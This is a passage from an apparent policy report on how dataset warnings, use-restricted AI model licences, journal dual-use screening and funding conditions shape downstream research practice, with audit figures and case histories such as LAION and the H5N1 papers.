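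Researchers could estimate the effect of the conference rules with difference-in-differences, comparing the change in the share of papers using DukeMTMC-ReID at CVPR after November 2021 with the change at computer-vision conferences that had no rule. The result would probably understate the effect, because authors often send a rejected paper to another conference and may drop the dataset from all their papers so that they can submit them anywhere.

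### LAION's advice and what outsiders found

LAION, a non-profit organisation based in Germany, publishes large lists of links to pictures on the web, with their captions. Developers use them to train models that generate or interpret images. LAION-400M, from 2021, has about 414 million entries. Each entry has a tag with an estimate of whether the picture is explicit, which serves as a kind of warning to anyone who downloads the list.

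LAION's tag for explicit content was unreliable. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined the 34,516 entries whose captions contained "desi", a word for people and things from South Asia. In 34% of them, the caption or web address also contained a word from a short list that included "porn" and "sex". The tag rated 79% of those entries as unlikely to be explicit. The list was crude, since it also included "hot" and "adult", but a builder who trusted the tag would probably have kept many explicit pictures. They also found racist slurs and images of rape in the dataset.

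In 2022 LAION released LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion entries. It recommended the dataset for research and advised against using it for finished industrial products, because research into the safety of models trained on such data was still under way. That year Stability AI and its partners trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B and released it under a licence that allowed commercial use. Google's researchers trained their image generator, Imagen, partly on LAION-400M but did not release it to the public at first. One reason they gave was the pornographic and racist material in their training data.

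In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION promptly took its datasets offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. It urged people who still had the old version to switch.

LAION's advice against using LAION-5B in industrial products did not stop the best-known model trained on it from becoming a commercial product, although other companies may have followed the advice unnoticed. Thiel's report led LAION to withdraw the dataset and release a new version. But this comparison does not show whether it matters who gives the warning, because Thiel reported child sexual abuse images, which are a crime to possess in most countries. LAION and its users therefore had a legal reason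 to act on the report that they did not have for following the advice.

The cleaned version has the same limit as the earlier withdrawals. LAION distributes links, so it can correct its own list, but it cannot delete pictures developers have already downloaded or retrain models they have already built.

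## Use restrictions written into licences

LAION only advised against using its dataset in industrial products. A use-restricted licence turns such advice into a condition, so a builder who ignores it may break a contract or lose the right to use the work. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined about 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face. It found use restrictions on 12.1% and open-source licences, which allow any use, on 61.5%. Chae and colleagues found custom licences with use restrictions on 17.8% of the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026.

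### How an OpenRAIL licence works

The best-known licences of this kind are the Open Responsible AI Licences, or OpenRAIL. They let people use, modify and sell a model without paying royalties, as long as they avoid certain uses and pass the restrictions on. BigCode, an open research project, chose one for StarCoder, a model that writes code.

The *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, lists 14 forbidden uses. They include creating malware, harassing people, offering medical advice as a substitute for a professional's, and making fully automated decisions in law enforcement or asylum cases. Many of the rules concern deliberate harm, but a well-meaning builder could easily break one by publishing the model's output without disclosing that a machine generated it. BigCode explains that a company selling a coding assistant must tell its users that the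 output is machine-generated, even if that seems obvious.

Anyone who shares StarCoder or a modified version must impose the same restrictions, or similar ones with the same purpose, on whoever receives it. Sharing includes offering the model as an online service. In BigCode's example, a company that fine-tunes the model for a coding assistant must put the restrictions in its terms of service, though it can use its own wording. People who share the model must also keep its model card and document their changes to at least the same standard, so they may not delete the ordinary caveats in the card.

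StarCoder's licence grants copyright and patent rights and is also a contract between the user and the licensor, so the licensor could sue a user who breaks it. BigCode also makes people accept the terms before downloading the model, which would help prove that they agreed.

It is less clear who could sue someone further down the chain. *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (Mitchell, 2023) examines an earlier licence from BigScience, on which BigCode based its own. According to the copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, the restrictions exist so the licensor can act against misuse. Builders must include them as "an enforceable provision" in their own agreements, but Mitchell, a lawyer, could not tell who would be entitled to enforce them. If someone used a company's improved version of a BigScience model to harass a person online, the victim might have no right to sue, and it is uncertain whether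 BigScience could sue or whether the company would have to. BigCode rewrote the relevant paragraphs, but its licence does not expressly give victims a right to sue either.

### Two audits of licence labels

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined whether applications have the same type of licence as the models they use. They took 9,112 models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face and searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned them. They analysed the structure of the code to exclude files that mentioned a model without running it, such as in a comment. This left 136,375 GitHub entries using 6,999 models. They used ScanCode to identify the licences in each project's licence and notice files, and grouped them into categories. One category, "ML licences", covers OpenRAIL, Meta's Llama licences and others with use restrictions. Only 0.4% of the applications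 that used a model with such a licence had a licence in the same category. Nearly all the rest had a permissive licence, which allows almost any reuse if people keep the licence text and credits.

In July 2026 the group extended this work to training data. In *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), they traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. They linked datasets to models using the training data developers declared on Hugging Face, and models to applications by searching code. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three works had no clear licence. The researchers measured how often the other 87,639 chains preserved licence categories.

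Use-restricted licences carried over in 55.8% of steps from dataset to model, but in only 4.2% of steps from model to application. Permissive licences carried over from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while every category with stronger obligations did so in less than 7%.

The two audits used different samples and counted differently, so the rise from 0.4% to 4.2% does not show that builders became ten times more careful. The 2026 audit covers only models whose developers declared their training data, about 7.1% of those on Hugging Face, and such developers may attract more careful users. It also counts chains, so an application counts once for every dataset its model declares. Suppose one of 250 applications that use restricted models keeps the licence, or 0.4%. If its model declares ten datasets and the other models declare one each, ten of 259 chains keep the licence, or 3.9%.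 Counting chains could therefore explain most of the rise by itself, but the published figures do not show whether it did.

### Multiplying the steps

The two rates from 2026 give a rough prediction for the whole chain:

0.558 × 0.042 ≈ 0.023

Of 1,000 chains that start with a use-restricted dataset, about 558 would lead to a model with the same type of licence, and about 23 would lead to an application with that type of licence.

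The measured rate can be higher than this for two reasons. First, the steps may not be independent. A research group that publishes its own dataset, model and demonstration under one licence keeps that licence at both steps, so chains that keep their licence at the first step may be unusually likely to keep it at the second. Second, an application's developer may happen to choose the dataset's licence category even though the model's was different.

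Copyleft licences, which require people who share derivatives to use the same or compatible terms, can appear to survive from dataset to application by coincidence. They survived 0.9% of steps from dataset to model and 39.0% of steps from model to application, which gives a combined survival rate of only 0.35%. But about 6.3% of the application licences in the 2025 audit were copyleft. If developers using the other 99.1% of models chose copyleft at that rate, about 6.2% of the chains would regain it by chance, bringing the apparent survival rate to about 6.6%. Nearly all of that apparent survival would be unrelated to the dataset's licence. For use-restricted licences, coincidence would add less than 0.1 percentage points, because so few applications have one.

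### Comparing licences with their usual frequency

The 95.1% for permissive licences needs the same correction. Most developers on GitHub choose a permissive licence anyway, so an application's licence can match its model's even if the developer never read the model's licence. The table compares the rates from the 2025 audit with each category's share of all the application licences the audit recorded.

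| Model's licence | Applications in the same category | Share of all application licences |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Share-alike (weaker copyleft) | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Use-restricted | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Applications that used permissive models were hardly more likely than others to have a permissive licence. When an application has the same permissive label as its model, this is mainly because its developer picked the same one, which tells us little about whether they followed the model's terms. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, tested this more directly by looking for the copyright notices that permissive licences require people to keep. Among models that included both a full licence text and a notice, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications (5.75%) preserved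 the notice. The search required matching text, so it would have missed reworded notices, but builders seem to drop the terms of permissive licences nearly as often as they drop use restrictions.

### Why copyleft does better

Jewitt and colleagues suggest that copyleft carries over to applications because software developers are used to it and have had tools for checking it for decades, but no comparable tools exist for use restrictions. The 25.3% in the table is four times what we would expect from copyleft's general popularity, so coincidence alone probably doesn't explain it.

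But the other rows fit this explanation poorly. Applications using non-commercial models matched them about seven times as often as expected, even though many non-commercial licences are Creative Commons licences, designed for creative works rather than software. The share-alike category includes long-established software licences that the same tools recognise, yet its rate was only 1.7%. Developers also have tools for checking permissive licences, but they still lose the notices.

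The terms of each licence probably matter more. A strong copyleft licence requires the whole derivative work to have compatible terms, so a developer who complies may have to change the application's own licence. Share-alike licences often allow people to combine the work with code under other terms, and OpenRAIL allows any licence that includes the restrictions. The audits compare labels, so they are better at detecting compliance with copyleft than with the others. Companies also have a legal reason to check their compliance with copyleft, since a French appeal court awarded substantial damages in 2024 for breaches of one such licence. Developers who prefer copyleft may also choose models that already have it.

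Software often has a different licence from the components it uses, even where licence tools are well established. In *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders*, Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues (2026) studied 9.3 million ordinary software packages in five ecosystems. Depending on the ecosystem, in 12.3% to 57.4% of the links they examined, a package used a component with a stricter licence than its own. They note that a more permissive licence downstream does not necessarily break the original terms.

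### What a lost label means

These figures are hard to interpret, and StarCoder is an example. In the July 2026 audit, 321 applications used the model and had a known licence, and 314 of them did not have a use-restricted one. Jewitt and colleagues conclude that no record of the prohibitions survives for these applications.

That may be true of the application's files, but many such projects contain only code that downloads the model from Hugging Face. Whoever runs the code then has to accept StarCoder's licence there, whatever licence the application has. The developer may not have shared the model at all, so the duty to pass on the restrictions may not apply. An ordinary licence on the application's own code can also be accurate. BigCode releases its own source code under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, because the OpenRAIL licence covers only the model.

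The loss is more serious if a developer bundles the model with the application or offers it as an online service. A customer of a coding assistant has no reason to visit Hugging Face, so they will learn about the restrictions only if the company passes them on. The company could do this in its terms of service, which the audits did not examine.

A missing label is not evidence of misuse either. Most people who build coding tools presumably don't want to create malware or decide asylum cases, with or without a licence. The rule about disclosing machine-generated output would be a better test, because an ordinary builder might break it through carelessness. Researchers could check whether the 321 applications tell users that a machine wrote the code, and compare them with similar applications built on models without this rule. This would measure what builders do, which neither audit tries to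 do.

### Losses between models

The duty to pass on restrictions is clearer when someone publishes a modified model, because the derivative usually contains the original or depends directly on it. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined 908,449 Hugging Face models with a declared parent or derivative in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*. They found that 13.2% dropped restrictive terms from an earlier model, for example by replacing a Llama licence with Apache 2.0. That percentage is a share of all the models, including those with no restrictions to inherit, so the rate among models that inherited restrictions must be higher.

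| Method of making the derivative | Parents without a licence | Derivatives without a licence | Restrictive licence replaced by a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter (a small add-on to a model) | 4.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | 10.2% | 25.9% | 8.1% |
| Merging several models | 35.9% | 62.5% | 3.0% |
| Quantisation (storing a model less precisely) | 22.0% | 29.7% | 4.1% |

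A permissive licence that replaced a restrictive one is more misleading than a missing licence, which at least gives a careful builder a reason to look at the parent model. The permissive licence implies that there are no restrictions to look for. Han and colleagues did not ask developers about their beliefs, but suggest that those who have spent money and used private data on fine-tuning may believe the result is entirely their own.

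Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, also found licence conflicts among 317,133 language models. They listed the distinct sequences of licences from parent model to derivative and judged 34.8% of them incompatible. Changes from an AI licence with restrictions to an ordinary licence accounted for 19.3% of the incompatibilities. When the researchers used a classifier to fill in missing licences, they uncovered many more individual conflicts, but the incompatible share rose only to 36.8%.

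### Whether anyone could enforce the terms

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that many use restrictions may be unenforceable. A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An automated training process produces them, and a court could regard them as purely functional, in which case copyright would not protect them. The licensor would then have to rely on contract law.

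Lost licence labels matter more if model weights have no copyright. Copyright restricts everyone who copies a work, but a contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. Without copyright, OpenRAIL restrictions reach a new user only if each person who shares the model gets the next one to agree to them. Someone who receives the model under a plain Apache licence has not agreed to those restrictions. Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material that copyright does not protect.

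Chae and colleagues add that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. BigCode requires people who download StarCoder directly to click "I accept", which addresses this objection for them but not for people who get the model from someone else. When a developer publishes an acceptable use policy alongside a permissive licence, as Alibaba does for its Qwen models, the licence may override the policy.

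According to Henderson and Lemley, no developer had sued for damages or an order to stop misuse under such terms by late 2024, although companies had suspended some accounts. They consider this telling because there were good test cases. People had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which the licences on such models almost universally prohibit. The San Francisco City Attorney sued operators of websites that made such images with modified open models, but under state law, not a licence. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues still described use restrictions as untested in court.

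Developers would also have to discover the misuse. McDuff and colleagues support use-restricted licences but acknowledge that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". Existing software can show that an application contains a certain model but may not show what people do with it. BigCode reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, but StarCoder has no built-in way to do this. Only someone who hosts the model as an online service can cut off a user.

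Mitchell nevertheless thinks a believable threat of legal action can deter people, at least those who read the terms and have something to lose. Even an uncertain threat could therefore influence cautious companies, though probably not anonymous harassers.

### The case against restricting use

Some critics object to use restrictions even if they work. Such restrictions conflict with the freedom to run software for any purpose, and BigCode accepts that its licence does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Henderson and Lemley worry more about letting companies write rules for the public. A licence that forbids harassment may also forbid competition. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for example, prohibited using the model's output to improve most other large language models. Courts that made such licences easier to enforce could strengthen both kinds of terms. Henderson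 and Lemley would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly, which would also bind people who never saw a licence.

Use restrictions can burden developers who intend no misuse. McDuff and colleagues describe how the creators of Dolma, a text dataset, replaced its use-restricted licence with a more open one, which allowed them to release models trained on it under Apache 2.0. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Stable Diffusion's developers switched from a restricted licence to an open one and back.

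*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that the people revising the criteria for digital public goods put the "do no harm" requirement in separate criteria rather than in the licence, partly because enforcement downstream is weak. The paper still recommends responsible AI licences as a way to express expectations, alongside other oversight.

Mitchell suggests that some developers may want a licence mainly to feel, or appear, blameless for what others do with their work. A licence meant to prevent misuse could require builders to enforce its terms and report suspected violations, and could let victims sue. It would be a more credible threat than OpenRAIL, but it would also give builders more reason to choose a model without restrictions.

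## Screening life-science papers for dual use at publication

A journal can ask authors to change a paper or refuse to publish it, whereas a licence can only restrict what people do with a work after its release. Some life-science journals have screened papers for possible misuse for more than twenty years, and AI conferences introduced ethics review much later.

### How screening began

In early 2001, Australian scientists published a paper on mousepox, a virus that is not dangerous to people. While trying to develop a contraceptive for controlling rodents, they had produced a virus that killed many of the mice, including immunised and genetically resistant ones. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, recounts the fear that the same approach could make smallpox deadlier. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, points out that the researchers and the editors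 of the *Journal of Virology* had no access to classified information about the spread of smallpox stocks. They were therefore poorly placed to judge the risk.

The scientists later argued that earlier work by others, and their own work after 2001, also indicated how to make viruses more lethal. Hardly anyone had reacted to those studies. Publicity evidently helps determine which papers cause alarm.

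After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, editors, scientists and US officials met in Washington to discuss what journals should do. Their *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (Journal Editors and Authors Group, 2003) states that an editor may sometimes conclude that the harm of publishing a paper outweighs the benefits, in which case it "should be modified, or not be published". The group also promised to publish enough detail for others to reproduce the work, which is often the detail needed to misuse it. The 32 signatories included the editors of *Nature* and *Science* and two scientists, Eckard Wimmer and Ariella Rosengard, whose own papers on poliovirus and smallpox had caused concern the year before.

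In 2005 the US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Because someone could misuse nearly any biology research, the board introduced the category "dual use research of concern" (DURC) to separate out a few worrying studies. It can advise journals but not overrule them. The National Academy of Sciences' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) lists the six manuscripts that federal agencies asked the board to review between 2005 and 2012.

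| Manuscripts | Received | Main changes the board requested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two on the 1918 influenza virus | September 2005 | Text on public-health benefits, and an editorial | Published with an editorial |
| One on the genetic diversity of smallpox virus | November 2005 | Context, such as biosafety measures and benefits | Published |
| One on an experimental anthrax vaccine | November 2011 | Scientific corrections, and revisions to prevent sensational coverage | Published |
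| Two on H5N1 bird flu | November 2011 | Removal of key details, and text on benefits, risks and biosafety | Published in full after revision |

The board asked for new wording in every case, but much of it was not a warning. An explanation of how a study benefits public health may reassure journalists and politicians, but it doesn't show another laboratory what to avoid. The board also didn't always get the text it wanted. *Science* published its paper on the 1918 virus with an editorial but without the board's changes to the text.

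### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two teams with US government funding were studying whether H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people, could start spreading easily between mammals. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both produced viruses that spread through the air between ferrets. About 60% of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, although this figure is disputed because it leaves out people who never saw a doctor.

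Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. In December 2011 all 23 members of the board voted to recommend that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board also wanted the authors to describe their goals, the potential benefits, the risk assessments they made before starting, and their safety and security measures. It wanted them to add that attention to biosafety is part of the responsible conduct of all life-science research, which was the closest of its requests to a caveat for other laboratories.

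The journals agreed to remove the details, although they had no legal duty to. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government write a plan for giving the details to scientists who needed them.

Soon afterwards, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of research for 60 days, then extended the moratorium to about a year. The moratorium is the clearest change in laboratory practice in the history of dual-use screening, but a written caveat did not cause it, because neither paper had appeared yet. The researchers stopped during a heated public dispute, probably in part to avoid stricter rules.

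In February 2012, participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that the journals should publish both papers in full. The US government then asked the board to consider revised manuscripts with more information about how the viruses spread. In March the board reversed its decision and recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

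The board explained that the new information had made the research seem less dangerous and more useful. One member, Ken Berns, gave Holtcamp another reason, that "they couldn't make redaction work". No good international system existed for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency wanted to run one. Another member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter of "a bias toward finding a solution" that would get the board out of a difficult situation. If Berns and Osterholm were right, full publication does not show that the board's first assessment of the danger was mistaken.

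### Between open publication and classification

US policy also made redaction difficult. Under National Security Decision Directive 189, which the Reagan administration issued in 1985, the government leaves the results of fundamental research open unless it classifies them. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018), Imperiale and Casadevall, both former members of the board, describe this as a choice between open publication and classification, with "nothing in between".

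Classification was impractical for the H5N1 papers. Both teams had worked in unclassified laboratories, and the United States could not classify the Dutch team's research. By the time scientists submit a paper, they may also have presented the results at meetings or discussed them with colleagues.

Harris (2016), a security researcher, testified to a National Academies committee that fundamental research is exempt from US export controls only if scientists publish it and share it broadly. If they redact part of a paper, they may need an export licence before showing that part to a foreign colleague. Harris thought licensing could be a useful, orderly way to decide who should see the information. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the H5N1 paper to an American journal.

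The directive does not oblige journals to publish, and authors and editors can still agree to leave out details. In 2013 they withheld the genetic sequence of a new botulinum toxin that seemed to have no antidote, though later work showed that existing antitoxins neutralised it. But when authors or editors refuse, officials can do little. In 2005 the US health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a model of an attack on the milk supply. The journal's representatives met officials, then published the paper as accepted, with a commentary. That year the editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, wrote that officials deserved a hearing but "can't order the nonpublication of a paper" merely because they consider it sensitive.

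### How often journals find a problem

When NSABB (2010) reviewed journal policies, *Science* required authors and reviewers to alert the editors to possible misuse, whereas *Nature* left this to its editors. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes a more elaborate system at the American Society for Microbiology. Software searches manuscripts for worrying terms, including the names of dangerous agents, and people check each manuscript against a set of questions. The editor-in-chief reviews any flagged paper and may consult a committee that includes current and former board members.

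Most journals had no such screening when David Resnik and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 400 life-science journals. Holtcamp reports that 155 replied. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term, and another seemed to think a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. A later survey reached 127 chief editors. The table combines the two surveys with figures from publishers.

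| Sample | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 155 life-science journals | Had a written dual-use policy | 7.7% |
| The same 155 journals | Had reviewed a dual-use paper in the past five years | 5.8% |
| 127 chief editors | Had experience of biosecurity review | 11 (8.7%) |
| 16,000 manuscripts submitted to ASM journals after 2003 | Received extra biosecurity review | 3 (0.02%) |
| 74,000 biology manuscripts submitted to the Nature group, 2005–2008 | Had identified dual-use potential | 28 (0.04%) |

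The 7.7% is about 12 journals. If editors with a policy were more likely to answer, the true share was lower, down to 3% if none of the 245 journals that didn't answer had one. Policies now seem more common, at least among prominent journals. Roughly half of the top life-science journals have one, compared with 22% of AI journals.

ASM's newer figures are similar to its old ones. In 2017 the society told the National Academies that about 0.04% of manuscripts submitted each year mentioned an agent covered by US DURC policy, and that it rejected none solely because of DURC. Gordon and colleagues found that by 2023 ASM's journals had never rejected or redacted a paper over dual-use concerns, though they had published some with editorials. Springer reserves the right to decline a paper whose risks outweigh its benefits, but its policy page, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, gives no count of refusals.

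Nightingale, in *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals* (2015), describes an editor elsewhere who had rejected two papers for security reasons, one about smallpox evading diagnostic tests and one modelling anthrax attacks. Another journal later published the smallpox paper. Bezuidenhout and Morrison (2016), however, wrote in *Between Scylla and Charybdis* that no journal had yet rejected a paper for security reasons, and none of the 127 chief editors reported doing so. Harris knew of no rejections besides these two in roughly the first decade of the board's existence, but there may have been more, since nobody collects these decisions across journals.

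Counting rejections also leaves out some of what editors do. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2014), editors have on several occasions persuaded authors to redact or modify details. A paper changed this way would count as published, even though screening had affected what readers could learn from it.

### Whether low numbers mean that screening fails

Rappert finds it remarkable that reviewers have flagged so little. After 2001 the US government spent billions of dollars more on biodefence research, much of it on the sort of work that should raise concerns, yet discussions kept returning to the same few experiments.

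Rappert attributes this to the review procedures, which make it very hard to conclude that risks outweigh benefits. Reviewers usually assume that research is beneficial but want evidence that it is dangerous. They would have to estimate whether unknown people might use one paper to build an unspecified weapon in the future, and official frameworks do not explain how to do this. They also judge papers one at a time. Since most papers add only a little to earlier work, their authors can nearly always argue that the dangerous knowledge was already available. Rappert would rather ask which lines of research deserve funding.

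Rappert also criticises how people evaluate screening. Resnik and colleagues, for example, found that few journals had a policy and recommended that more adopt one, but did not examine whether existing reviews had achieved anything. In Rappert's words, "the utility of reviews was assumed". Published lists of review procedures may therefore give the public more confidence than the evidence justifies.

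This criticism of the evidence is sound, but a low rate of flags doesn't show that reviewers miss much, because we can't tell from the counts how many submissions were dangerous. If one in 10,000 of the Nature group's 74,000 submissions was dangerous, there were about seven such papers, and the 28 flags could have included all of them. If one in 500 was dangerous, there were 148, and the editors missed at least 120.

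An independent search of the same submissions would help settle the matter. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search of 52,713 papers on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review. They searched titles and abstracts for terms from official control lists, found 2,361 matches, and had the language model GPT-4.1 rate the 1,000 most recent. It flagged 232, including 114 under the categories for DURC. If the other 1,361 matches were flagged for DURC at the same rate, the total would be about 0.5% of all the papers, more than ten times the Nature group's rate.

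The flags don't show that these papers were dangerous. Experts did not check the flags on any large scale, and on nine of the 17 criteria the model's repeated ratings were too inconsistent to meet even the usual minimum for exploratory work. A second model gave the same 1,000 papers an average score about one-sixth as high. An editor who reads the whole paper may also have good reason to dismiss a concern raised by the abstract. Holtcamp cites a review of 734 research registrations in which the initial screening flagged 1.6%. After a closer look, the reviewers concluded that nobody could readily use any of the work to harm the public.

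### Earlier self-screening and rare disasters

Defenders of screening can reply that journals see few dangerous papers because authors have already changed their plans. In a 2007 survey of American Association for the Advancement of Science members interested in the life sciences, nearly one in six said they had changed their research because of worries about bioterrorism. Some had changed whom they worked with or how they communicated their results, and others had decided against doing the work at all.

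Only 16% of the people sent the questionnaire completed it, and those who had made changes may have been more likely to respond. But even if nobody else had made changes, between 2% and 3% of everyone sent the questionnaire would have. This is far higher than the rates at which journals flag papers, though the figures aren't directly comparable because a researcher can write many papers. Rappert, who cites the survey, takes it as a sign that researchers have concerns that formal reviews don't pick up.

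It is less clear that journals caused these changes, since the researchers could have been reacting to the anthrax letters, new laws or their colleagues. Other evidence suggests that such caution was unusual. Between 2004 and 2008, British researchers held seminars with about 3,000 life scientists on several continents and, according to Harris, found that very few had thought about how someone might misuse their work.

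Another reply is that screening exists for rare cases. If a single paper could help someone start a pandemic, catching it might justify checking many thousands of harmless ones. Harris similarly thinks limits on publication should be very rare. Screening also takes only modest work if few papers need detailed review.

Screening shouldn't be judged by the number of papers it flags, but it still has to stop the rare dangerous one. Its record on this is poor. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (2021) lists disputes over the 1918 virus, H5N1, another bird flu and the synthesis of horsepox. Editors and advisers eventually favoured publication in every case. They may have been right each time, but the cases don't show that the system could keep a dangerous method out of print, and one of the two papers Nightingale describes was published elsewhere after being rejected.

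In 2010 the board found that no journal had a policy for papers that raised dual-use concerns but failed on scientific merit. Authors could submit such papers to another journal without its editor learning of the concern, much as authors can submit a paper flagged for ethics to another AI conference without the flag following it. Authors can also post a paper online before any journal sees it. At a 2025 meeting on WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, publishers and editors were still discussing these alternative routes and differing definitions of dual-use research.

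At an international meeting in 2008, journal editors said they were uncomfortable being the only gatekeepers and asked for research to be reviewed from the start of a project. Later US funding policies partly introduced such review. More recently, Resnik has called for journals to be transparent about their own reviews. If journals published even anonymous summaries of the papers they flagged and what they did about them, outsiders could begin to test Rappert's criticism.

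### Whether added text changes laboratory work

Journals almost never reject a paper over the risk of misuse, so the main visible result of screening is added text. Imperiale and Casadevall report that editors nearly always publish studies that raise dual-use concerns in full, usually after asking for more detail about safety and security, and often with an editorial on the work's scientific value.

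Nobody appears to have measured whether written safety caveats in papers change what other laboratories do. The surveys of editors cover their policies, and the publishers' figures cover only the period up to the decision to publish. For example, no study seems to have checked whether scientists who read the biosafety text added to the H5N1 papers used stricter containment in their own experiments.

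There is some reason to expect written safety caveats to change what other laboratories do. A description of the precautions a team took is more useful than a general call for caution, because other teams can copy them. Well-meaning scientists also want to avoid accidents. Harris notes that US laboratories reported 201 potential releases of dangerous agents in 2015, nearly all of which involved possible exposure of workers, though none caused illness. But laboratories that handle such agents already have to follow safety rules, so they may learn little from written caveats, and caveats would not deter a terrorist.

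An editorial could even have the opposite effect. Rappert observes that identifying research as concerning has sometimes made it seem more valuable, because it suggests threats governments need to understand. Many of the best-known experiments led to further work around the world, which scientists justified partly as biodefence. Some of this work would have happened anyway because the results were scientifically important. But an editorial that explains why a dangerous experiment matters gives other laboratories a reason to continue the work.

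Researchers could study whether written safety caveats affect later work by comparing the precautions reported in experiments that built on flagged papers with those in similar experiments that built on unflagged papers. They would have to account for changes in safety rules and for the greater danger of the flagged research. Only 28 of 74,000 submissions were flagged, so they would also need records from many publishers.

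## Conditions on funding and laboratory work in the life sciences

Funding agencies, unlike journals, can set conditions before an experiment begins and withdraw the money if a scientist breaks them. American life scientists have worked under such conditions since the 1970s, when a warning written by researchers became a condition of receiving grants.

### From Asilomar to the NIH guidelines

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different sources. They worried, for example, about creating bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics. The letter was not binding, but researchers generally observed it. It named particular experiments and asked only for a delay, so it was much easier to follow than a general call for care. The field was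 also small enough that colleagues would probably have noticed a breach.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They concluded that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, for instance by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. They also advised against the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

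The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this advice into guidelines in 1976 and required its grant holders to follow them. The guidelines are still a term of NIH awards, and NIH (2026) requires institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material to register a biosafety committee. Many experiments need the committee's approval, so the caution no longer depends on each scientist knowing about Asilomar and choosing to act on its advice.

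### Dual-use rules from 2012 to 2024

The Asilomar scientists were mainly concerned with accidents. The US government had no general policy on paying for research that someone might misuse until March 2012, when it issued one during the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers. Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014), in *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, describe its four steps:

1. Check whether the project uses any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins.
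2. Check whether it includes any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible.
3. If both apply, decide whether the project meets the definition of DURC.
4. If it does, assess the risks and benefits and decide how to reduce the risks.

The funding agency could then ask for a different design or stricter containment, limit publication, or end the funding. In September 2014, a second policy required universities and other institutions to oversee such work as well.

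Lev and Samimian-Darash doubted that scientists could carry out the fourth step. Scientists can estimate a study's benefits, how much damage its misuse could do, and how much skill that would take, but not how likely misuse is. That depends on whether any group intends it, which only intelligence agencies would know. Reviewers who guess may approve a dangerous project or stop a useful one. Later policies allowed intelligence agencies to contribute information, although the agencies may not be willing to share much.

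In 2014 US government laboratories shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a culture of a mild flu virus with H5N1. These incidents led the White House to pause funding that October for gain-of-function research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, much of it is harmless, and the broad term has confused the debate ever since.

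The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, ended its pause in December 2017 with a new framework. It covered any experiment likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, whatever the starting organism, with exceptions for some surveillance and vaccine work. Officials above the funding agency reviewed these projects against eight criteria. One required the pathogen to be a credible source of a future pandemic, so that scientists would not create a danger in order to study it.

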